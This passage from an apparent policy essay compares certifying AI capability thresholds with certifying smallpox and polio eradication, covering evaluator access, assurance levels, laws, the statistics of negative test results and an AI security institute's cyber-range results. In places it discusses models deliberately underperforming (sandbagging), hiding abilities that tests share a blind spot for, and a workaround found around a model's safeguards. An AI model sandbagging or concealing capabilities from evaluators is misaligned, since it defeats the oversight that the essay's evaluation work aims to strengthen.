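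OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to delay publication or to remove confidential information, though it may not ask for removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but less so when a model has crossed a threshold, since the safeguards ought to start at once.

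Transluce's disputes with OpenAI go to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted findings. This is better than an appeal that ends with management, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

The most serious limit for certification in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it may test at least one. Astra was unreleased when OpenAI suspected that the model had reached the Critical level. An assessor bound by the same rule could have reported its findings to the board's committee, but not to the public.

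Von Arx told NPR that the scopes were "very narrow", and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. That is about right, though Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential concession. Readers who know what an assessor was not allowed to see can discount its conclusions accordingly.

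### How much assurance a threshold finding needs

These arrangements are hard to compare because "independent evaluation" can mean anything from reading a company's summary to spending months inside its offices. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much an auditor takes on trust.

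- AAL-1 was the peak of practice at the time. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements, and they assess risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
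- AAL-3 would take still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It is not yet feasible either.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1, since it drew mainly on information that Anthropic supplied. Its later study of AI research at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because METR staff examined internal data and interviewed employees.

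AAL-1 may be enough to certify that a model has crossed a threshold if someone can demonstrate the capability, because witnesses to a successful attack don't need to trust the developer's account of the model's training. They must still check that the defences were real and that no person helped the model.

Certifying that a model has not crossed a threshold requires at least AAL-2, because the certifier has to know that it tested the most capable version with the best available tools and that no one left out a worrying result. The threshold for automating AI research requires AAL-2 whether the finding is that it has been crossed or not, because the relevant facts are about how the company works, and an outsider can't, for example, measure the pace of research at Anthropic by sending questions to Claude.

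Even at AAL-2, a developer could hide a stronger model or train the one under test to fail. Until someone makes AAL-4 work, certifiers should state in any negative certificate that they assume the developer did neither. The smallpox commissions could not rule out concealment either. China had outbreaks in the mid-1960s that arose from an old practice of deliberately infecting people with smallpox material to protect them, and WHO learned of them only in 1984, four years after it had declared the disease eradicated. The declaration still held because those outbreaks had died out long before. A hidden model would not disappear on its own, so concealment is a greater threat to AI certification than it was to the certification of smallpox eradication.

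### What laws and public commitments require

All the access described so far depends on a developer's consent. Several laws and public commitments now mention outside evaluators, and some proposals would make testing compulsory.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role of outsiders | May they rule on a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Evaluators test the riskiest models; the EU's AI Office can demand access | Evaluators may not; the European Commission may, for the Act's own category |
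| California's SB 53 | In force | Whatever the developer invites them to do | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 | Mainly as in California, with a state office to oversee developers | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge; auditors due by 31 December | Audit or evaluation | No such power announced |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Licensed auditors verify safety claims and procedures | No; they report grave dangers to the government |
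| Microsoft's plan | Proposal | Governments test the most advanced models before release | Yes, governments would decide |
| Third Way's plan | Proposal | A government centre or licensed auditors vet models before release | Yes, on whether a model is safe to release |

The European Union's measures go furthest of those in force. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Developers could use the second exception often while so few organisations can do the testing.

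Under the code, the developer defines its own levels of risk and decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. But under the Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing "systemic risk", based largely on how capable the model is. This classification is an outsider's ruling on a threshold, but the threshold is broad. Crossing it brings a model under stricter duties and reveals little about whether the model could help a novice make a weapon.

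Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. The state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A court might therefore have to decide whether a company was honest about its finding, but would have little reason to decide whether the finding was correct.

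New York's RAISE Act is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state gives an outside expert the power to overturn a developer's finding.

According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set. An auditor hired on those terms would most naturally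 check procedures. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping the Accord pledge, which suggests that the wording leaves companies a lot of room in how they meet it.

The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, comes closest of any US bill to creating licensed certifiers. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, explains that the government would license private auditors, paid by the developers, to verify safety claims. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton mainly objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model.

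He wants that decision to be compulsory. Submitting models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, is currently voluntary, and he considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. He wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year and let either CAISI or licensed auditors vet models. His best evidence comes from June 2026, when the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Officials had the authority to suspend access to a model, but no published finding to justify the suspension or show when to lift it.

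Sexton's question, "Is this model safe to release?", is much broader than whether the model has crossed a threshold. The answer also depends on the safeguards, the likely attackers, the benefits and how much risk the public should accept. Those are matters for officials, not for the panel that reports what the model can do.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) keeps these jobs further apart. Companies would test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test the most advanced ones before release. Governments would also set the standards and keep authority over "consequential decisions", including graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. Under this scheme, a government could let independent experts determine whether a model has reached a threshold, although Microsoft doesn't propose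 a separate certifying panel. Microsoft develops AI itself and owns a large stake in OpenAI, which is a reason to look closely at who would write the standards. Its support for compulsory testing is still notable, since it would presumably have to submit its own most advanced models.

### Secrecy, security and who decides what to cut

Developers' most obvious objection to deep access is that outsiders could leak confidential information. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who knows one company's methods could unintentionally help the other. Anthropic's answer, a small team cut off from its own colleagues, seems sensible. Brundage and colleagues suggest further measures, such as showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyse information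 too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust the system's analysis.

Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These incidents are a good reason to keep model weights and secret documents off an evaluator's own computers. They are a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because an evaluator who works on the developer's premises and equipment adds only a few people to the many employees who can already see the same things.

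Publication is harder to settle. Developers have fair reasons to withhold some evidence, but Cotra disagrees with letting outsiders judge it in private. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. They can develop better ones only if they can see and criticise the evidence. Apollo Research is more optimistic, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

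How much a certifier should publish depends on the threshold. For one as concrete as breaking into hardened systems, experts largely agree on what would count, so a trusted panel could give a verdict without publishing the attack. METR and Anthropic saw the same private evidence on automated AI research, and both were unsure how to interpret it. When the evidence is that unclear, a verdict alone is worth much less, because a different group of experts might well have reached a different one. Publishing more would let outsiders test the reasoning, and where that is too dangerous, a second panel could review the full evidence independently.

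The developer should not decide what is cut from a report. An arbiter accepted by both sides in advance could read the disputed passage in confidence and rule within a few days. The developer would have to show that publication could cause a specific harm, and embarrassment would not count. Every published report would state what kind of evidence was missing, and a regulator would receive the full version so that someone who could act on the withheld information would still have it.

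The developer should not be able to cut or delay the verdict itself. A statement that a model has crossed a published threshold gives a competitor almost nothing to copy.

Access rules should also specify what happens when a developer refuses to provide evidence. If an assessor can only note the refusal in its report, the developer may prefer that to an unfavourable finding. The smallpox commissions dealt with this by withholding certification until they had the evidence they needed. A safety framework could similarly treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever the developer withholds evidence that the certifier reasonably requests. The developer could still withhold the evidence, but it would have to apply the safeguards required at that threshold.

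## Working out how much a negative result proves

Even a certifier with full access to a developer will spend much of its time examining tests that the model failed. A negative result, where a test or search doesn't find what it was meant to detect, proves little if the test would probably have missed the ability anyway. The strength of the result depends largely on the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects something that is present. Epidemiologists have had to quantify this because the only sign that a disease has gone is that people keep looking for it and stop finding it.

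### Waiting two years for smallpox and three for polio

The simplest method is to wait for a fixed time and see whether the disease reappears. For smallpox, WHO's experts set a somewhat arbitrary wait of two years, which turned out to be more than long enough. *The Certification of Eradication* records that health workers in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. WHO's smallpox unit later concluded that one year would be enough where an intensive search continued, but it kept to two for safety. A country with weaker surveillance could compensate by waiting longer.

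Polio is harder to rule out because it spreads mostly through people who don't look ill. Type 1 wild poliovirus, the only wild type still circulating, paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects who have no immunity. The Americas were certified polio-free in 1994, three years after their last case. A model published by Eichner and Dietz in 1996 supported this waiting period. According to *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019), it simulated infections in an imaginary population of 200,000 people in a fairly poor country. In the model, there was a 95% probability that the virus had died out after three years without a paralytic case.

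That figure depends on the assumption that health services report every paralytic case, as Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*. If services report only half of them, three years without a report is weaker evidence. In *Polio Certification*, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, therefore requires both at least three years without wild polio in every country of a region and surveillance that meets a set standard.

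In 2022 the global polio commission recommended a more "flexible" approach. GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* explains that genetic analysis and sewage testing might now give enough confidence in less than three years. The commission was right that a number of years means little by itself. In October 2025 a border closure stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to the laboratory in Pakistan that tests them, according to the commission's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting*. Until a laboratory tests those samples, a lack of reported cases there is partly due to missing test results.

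### Turning a negative result into a probability

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a negative result should change someone's mind. The calculation uses the test's sensitivity, Se, and the prior, p, which is the probability that the virus was present as judged before the test.

Suppose 100 countries each have a 50% chance of still having polio, so about 50 have it and 50 do not. A surveillance system with a sensitivity of 0.6 finds the virus in 30 of the 50 infected countries and misses it in 20. If the system never raises a false alarm, the 50 polio-free countries also get negative results, so 50 of the 70 negative results are correct, or 71%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the system misses only five infected countries, and 50 of the 55 negative results are correct, or 91%.

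The general formula does the same sum with probabilities:

P(absent, given a negative result) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p)

The top of the fraction covers the clean countries, all of which test negative. The bottom adds the infected countries that the system missed. With p = 0.5 and Se = 0.6, the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, as before.

The formula assumes perfect specificity, meaning the test is always negative when the virus is absent. This is reasonable for polio because laboratories follow up every positive sample. It is less reasonable for AI because a model can pass a test by memorising the answers. But false alarms weaken positive results more than negative ones. If the system in the first example had wrongly raised the alarm in one in five clean countries, the share of negative results that were correct would have dropped only from 71% to 67% (40 of 60).

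The probability that a virus is present, given that nobody has found it, is easily confused with the probability that nobody finds it, given that it is present. A 2017 modelling study reported a 22% chance of going at least three years between polio cases in an isolated population of 10,000, even if health workers detected every case. That seemed to undermine the three-year rule. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018) objected in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* that the figure covered only simulations in which the virus was known to be spreading. A certifier doesn't know whether the virus is spreading, and must also count the times when three years pass without a case because it has gone. The three researchers also got much lower figures when they reran the model.

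The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose a developer shows that its tests would miss a dangerous model only 10% of the time, which is a sensitivity of 0.9. This doesn't show that a model which passed has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, because that chance also depends on the prior probability that the model is dangerous.

### Building up sensitivity step by step

A surveillance system doesn't come with its sensitivity written on it. Nightingale and colleagues worked out the figure for Nigeria by breaking detection into steps and estimating the probability of each. For the system that looks for paralysed children, an infection leads to a detection only if all of the following happen:

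1. The infection causes paralysis (0.005, or one in 200).
2. The family seeks care and a health worker reports the case (about 0.9).
3. Staff collect two good stool samples in time (0.85 is the programme's target, though most of Nigeria did better).
4. The laboratory finds the virus in the samples (0.97).

Multiplying these gives 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.97 = 0.0037, so the system would detect about one infected child in 270. If 10 children are infected in a month, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)¹⁰, or about 4%. A certifier who began the month 50% confident that infection was absent would be 51% confident after a month with no detections. Nearly 190 children would have to be infected for the system to have an even chance of detecting at least one.

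Breaking the system into steps also shows where more effort would help. Perfect reporting, sampling and laboratory work would raise the chance of detecting one of the 10 children only from about 4% to 5%, because 199 infections in 200 would still cause no paralysis. Testing sewage avoids that problem because infected people shed the virus even when they aren't ill, but it covers only people who live near a sampling site. Nightingale and colleagues estimated that sewage testing in Nigeria had an average sensitivity of 96% in districts and months where the sites covered more than a tenth of the population. Across all districts and months, the average was 2.6%, because most districts had little or no sampling.

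For the whole country, the two systems together had a sensitivity of only 5% to 9% a month between 2014 and 2016, but the evidence from successive negative months adds up. At 7% a month, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months in a row is 0.93²³, or about 19%. Starting from a prior of 50%, the formula then gives an 84% probability that the virus has gone.

These figures also depend on what level of infection the system must detect. Nightingale and colleagues asked whether surveillance would notice the virus if it infected one child in 100,000 in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts. When they asked about one child in 10,000 instead, the answer looked reassuring after about a year. That level was too high, because the virus was still spreading below it. A claim that a test has 90% sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the test would detect 90% of the time.

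### How wild polio returned in Nigeria

On 24 July 2014 a child in Nigeria developed what looked like the country's last case of wild polio. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, estimated an 84% chance that type 1 virus had gone by the end of March 2015. His model followed the last few hundred or few thousand infections and calculated whether each chain would die out before it paralysed another child. He also made a testable forecast that, if the virus had survived, a new case would almost certainly appear by the end of 2015. He put the probability at 99% in his summary and 95% in his results. If no case appeared, he thought it would be reasonable to conclude that Africa was free of wild polio.

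Others were similarly optimistic. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* noted that under general models, three years or more without a case were needed to conclude that polio was gone, while under models built for northern Nigeria, one year could be enough. On 25 September 2015 WHO removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries. For certification, Nigeria still had to complete three years without a case.

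The rest of 2015 passed without a case. On 10 August 2016, health officials reported that polio had paralysed two small children in the north-eastern state of Borno in July. Two more cases followed in August. *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* (Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues, 2017) describes the investigation. The viruses were only distantly related to one another, and their nearest known relative had last been found in Borno in 2013. The virus had been spreading undetected in Nigeria for years, rather than returning from abroad.

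Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, controlled large parts of Borno at the time. About half of the state's settlements were out of reach of proper vaccination and surveillance, and no polio work took place in the areas that insurgents held. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023) reports that access was worst from 2014 to 2016, almost exactly when the country appeared to be free of polio. Many people in the programme had believed the trapped communities were too small and scattered to keep the virus going. Estimates from satellite images later put the number of children under five trapped there in December 2016 at about 468,800.

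The usual check on surveillance gave no warning. Some children become paralysed for reasons other than polio, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder of the nerves. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs* (Badizadegan and Thompson, 2025) explains that health officials compare the number of such cases with the number expected, because a district that reports too few is probably not looking hard enough. The target in Nigeria was two cases a year for every 100,000 children, and most districts reported at least ten times as many. Rates stayed above the target almost everywhere, even during the conflict. A district could evidently meet the target with cases from its safe towns, even if it reported none from the villages that nobody could enter.

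The virus's return doesn't prove the 84% estimate wrong, since an event with a 16% chance happens about one time in six. The forecast of a new case by the end of 2015 did worse, because the virus survived and then went undetected throughout a period in which Famulare had given it at most a 5% chance of going undetected. The most likely reason is one of his stated assumptions, that surveillance would find cases anywhere in proportion to its overall sensitivity. Because of this assumption, his model took no account of where infected people lived.

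Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues had warned in February 2015, in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, that gaps in surveillance could greatly reduce confidence that the virus had gone. They added that uneven reporting was especially harmful when the places most likely to have polio reported the least.

Applying their model retrospectively, Nightingale and colleagues calculated that the probability of absence had reached 85% by July 2016, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 90%. This is consistent with what happened, as they say, but two outcomes, both of which they knew in advance, are a weak test of a method that produces probabilities. They also partly justify their strict choice of one infection in 100,000 on the grounds that the looser one would have given the wrong answer for Nigeria. Using the model in Pakistan and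 Afghanistan before anyone knows the answer would be a better test.

After the outbreak, the programme worked to reach the places it had missed. Vaccinators entered some villages with an armed civilian force, and soldiers vaccinated children in others. Residents with mobile phones reported suspected cases and helped parents bring the children somewhere safe for testing. Forbi and colleagues report that by December 2017 the number of young children in completely inaccessible areas had fallen to about 157,000. The programme also expanded sewage sampling. *Public health round-up* records that an independent commission certified the African region free of wild polio on 25 August 2020, after four years without a case. Nightingale and colleagues put the probability that wild polio was absent from Nigeria by then at 98%.

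Searching indefinitely would not have brought that figure to 100%, because the model allows a chance of about one in 1,000 each month that someone brings the virus back from abroad. With a monthly sensitivity of 9%, confidence would level off at about 99%, the point at which the risk of a new importation adds as much doubt each month as searching removes. The AI counterpart of an importation is a new tool that makes an old model more capable.

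### When every test has the same blind spot

Nigeria's two surveillance systems show how much a second source of evidence can add. Nightingale and colleagues put the probability that the virus was absent in July 2016 at 75% based on results from paralysed children alone, 65% based on sewage alone, and 85% based on both. They modelled the two systems as independent, so the combined figure can be found by multiplying the odds that the virus was present. Those odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33, for the first system and 35 to 65, or 0.54, for the second. Their product is 0.18, which corresponds to an 85% probability of absence.

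That multiplication is valid only if the systems miss the virus for unrelated reasons. In Borno, the same insurgents kept out both the people looking for paralysed children and the people collecting sewage. If sewage sampling had missed exactly the same places, it would have added almost nothing, and the right answer would have been closer to 75%. Nightingale and colleagues found a slight tendency for the two systems to be weak in the same districts, and thought that allowing for it would lengthen the waiting time a little. Their comparison could not detect gaps within a district, where much of Borno's problem lay.

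A blind spot shared by all the tests limits how much negative results can prove. Suppose a certifier starts with a 50% probability that a model has a capability, then runs five tests, each with a 60% chance of detecting the capability if it is present. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and five negative results raise the probability that it is absent to 99%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the capability, if present, is somewhere none of the tests can reach. The chance that all five miss it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4⁵, or about 21%, so five negative results raise the probability of absence to only 83%, and another hundred tests of the same kind would leave it there.

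Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues found the same effect in a more realistic model of an under-vaccinated group within a well-monitored country. If the group had no contact with anyone else and health workers detected only 10% of its paralytic cases, it took almost six years without a detected case to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone. If health workers detected none, the researchers could not calculate a waiting time. But when a fifth of the group's contacts were with outsiders, surveillance inside the group hardly mattered, because the virus regularly spread to people whom health workers were watching. Nigeria discovered that the virus was still circulating in roughly this way, when families left the areas that health workers could not enter.

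AI tests can easily share a blind spot. Ten biology exams that all give the model the same weak software will all miss an ability that depends on better software. They will also miss an ability that the model's safety training stops it from showing, or one that it hides by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). In such cases, ten negative results are only slightly stronger evidence than one. A certifier would learn more from two tests that could miss an ability for different reasons, such as a written exam and a laboratory trial with novices. Even then, both would miss the ability if the model refused to help in both.

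### What 20 failed attempts prove about an AI model

Suppose that a model tries 20 times to break into a computer system and fails every time. If its true success rate is s, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − s)²⁰. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the success rate at which a run of failures this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − s)²⁰ = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

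The model could therefore succeed about one time in seven and still have a 5% chance of failing all 20 attempts. *REIN* (2026), a paper on making language models more reliable, uses the same formula to interpret batches of attempts with no correct answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) applies it to a mathematics question that a model failed 8,192 times, which still leaves an upper limit of about 0.04% on the model's success rate. For large numbers of attempts, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, so halving the limit takes twice as many attempts.

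| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 8,192 | 0.04% | Practically zero |

Whether a 1% success rate is dangerous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A hacker whose failed attempts go unnoticed can let the model try 300 times overnight, with about a 95% chance of at least one success. A novice following instructions for making a pathogen might spend weeks and a lot of money on each attempt, and might not be able to tell which one had worked. A certifier has to decide which success rate matters before choosing the number of attempts, just as Nightingale and colleagues had to decide the level of infection that surveillance should be able to detect.

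Developers do not always publish enough for anyone to do this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers and found that they had counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's came from a set of tasks, each of which counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. In its Gemini report, Google also counted a task as solved after one success, but allowed between five and 30 attempts, depending on the task's complexity. A reader therefore can't compare two such results without knowing how each company arrived at them. With only one result per developer, the paper does not show how common unclear reporting is.

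Pooling the attempts at different tasks gives the right upper limit only if every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model fails 20 tasks with 30 attempts at each, it has failed 600 times, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.5%. But the model may have no chance at 19 of the tasks and a 5% chance at the twentieth, in which case it would fail all 30 attempts at that one about a fifth of the time. The 600 failures also cover only 20 tasks. If the testers picked those tasks at random from a much larger collection, the model might still be able to do up to 14% of the collection.

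The step-by-step method that Nightingale and colleagues used for polio could help here too. To detect a dangerous ability, testers have to think of the right approach, provide good enough tools, get the model to make a real effort, and recognise success when they see it. If the probabilities of these four steps were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the test would have a sensitivity of 0.48. It would miss the ability slightly more often than it found it, even though each step would probably succeed. If the probability that the ability was absent was 50% before the test, a negative result would raise it to only 66%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, but writing them down would at least show which step a certifier was most worried about.

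*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds a mathematical model on the same idea. Each test has some probability of detecting a given level of danger, and testers estimate how dangerous an AI system is by the highest level that any test detects. This estimate is a lower bound, because the system may be able to do worse things that the tests missed.

We can be less confident that several negative findings are all correct than that any one of them is. Famulare's model gave Somalia, where another recent African case had occurred, about the same 84% chance of being free of polio as Nigeria. The probability that both countries were free was 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. Likewise, a certifier who was 95% sure that an AI model fell short of each of five unrelated thresholds would be only 77% sure that it fell short of all five.

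### Attackers do not choose their attempts at random

The upper limit of 14% applies to further attempts like the ones the testers made. Real users will try other methods and tell others which ones work. Suppose there are 1,000 ways of asking a model for help with an attack, and one always works while the others never do. Testers who try 20 at random have a 98% chance of missing it. They would be right to conclude that the average success rate is low, since it is 0.1%. But once someone discovers the working method and posts it online, everyone who copies it will succeed.

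Poliovirus also spreads from person to person, but it cannot deliberately seek out the places where surveillance is weakest or send instructions to other viruses. This difference generally makes the AI calculation too optimistic. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because professional testers are often more skilled than the novices a threshold concerns. If a team of experts can't get useful help out of a model in a month, most beginners probably can't either. The formula doesn't account for either difference, so a certifier has to judge how closely the testers resembled the people it is worried about.

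Repeated testing also provides less evidence about a model than about a virus. A hidden chain of infection keeps producing new cases that someone may notice, but a model's weights do not change between tests. Running the same test again reduces the risk that the model failed through bad luck, but it doesn't show whether an untried approach would succeed.

### Disagreement about the prior

People using Bayes' theorem may also disagree about the prior. Nightingale and colleagues used a prior of 50% for Nigeria, but found that this choice strongly affected how quickly confidence grew. They admit that 50% could be optimistic for a country that had found the virus only a month earlier, and suggest asking experts on each country for a better figure. Those experts could at least draw on decades of records showing how often polio had seemed to disappear and then come back.

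AI has much less of a record, and the existing evidence conflicts. A developer might argue for a low prior because its last model fell well short of the threshold, while a critic might argue for a high one because the new model is far better at nearly everything else. The table shows how sure each would be, after the same negative result, that the model lacked the ability.

| Prior probability that the ability is present | No test | Sensitivity 0.6 | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.99 |
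|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 22% | 53% | 92% |

A negative result from a weak test barely narrows the disagreement between the developer and the critic, while one from a very good test brings them close together, so improving the test is often a better use of time than arguing about the prior. Until such a test exists, a certifier could publish its estimate of the current test's sensitivity and the resulting probability for several priors. Readers could then see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about their starting points.

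How sure a certifier should be is a policy question, but the formula gives the test sensitivity needed to reach a given level of confidence. A certifier who initially saw a 10% chance that the ability was present would need a negative result from a test with a sensitivity of about 53% to become 95% sure that it was absent. If the initial estimate were 50%, the test would need a sensitivity of about 95%, and if it were 90%, about 99.4%.

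## Testing for the capability and checking the tests

Few AI capability tests have a measured sensitivity. A certifier can still judge roughly what a test would miss by looking at how it works, and can check the testers by planting something for them to find. The smallpox programmes checked their searchers in several such ways, and most of these methods have a usable counterpart in AI.

### Automated tasks and red-teaming

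The easiest evidence to gather comes from automated tasks, which a computer can set and mark thousands of times. These tasks are good for comparing models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security company ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is a large improvement, but without a pass mark fixed in advance, it doesn't show whether either model crossed a threshold.

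High scores can also mislead. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have been trained on data that included some of the older ones. A certifier who saw only the first score could not tell whether it overstated the model's ability to attack newer flaws.

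Short tasks also test skills one at a time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than any one of them, since a model with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps would complete them all only about one time in five.

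In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get a model to perform the dangerous task, and change their approach as they learn. They find abilities that a fixed set of questions would miss. When they fail, the result is hard to interpret, because another team might have tried something else. A certifier should at least ask for a log of what the team tried and how long it spent, so that a second team can start with what the first didn't try.

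### The break-in at Zero Energy

Simulated environments test whether a model can combine its skills. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a practice network for attacks), imitates a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path planted for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the new aim as testing whether models can find and use a way into a network where nobody has planted one.

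Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

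| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

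Several conditions favoured the models, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI system was watching for an attack and responding to it.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they worked badly in the simulation.
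- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
- An error in setting up a router let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could therefore reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Testing without safeguards is correct for a capability threshold. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, since a security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The router error removed a stage that AISI had meant to test, and only a rerun with the router fixed would show how much the error helped the model.

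Other conditions may have limited the models' performance. AISI thought better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve the results. The network was also small and tidy, with no real users or forgotten old machines, which are often the easiest way into a real company's network.

### What a verified success settles

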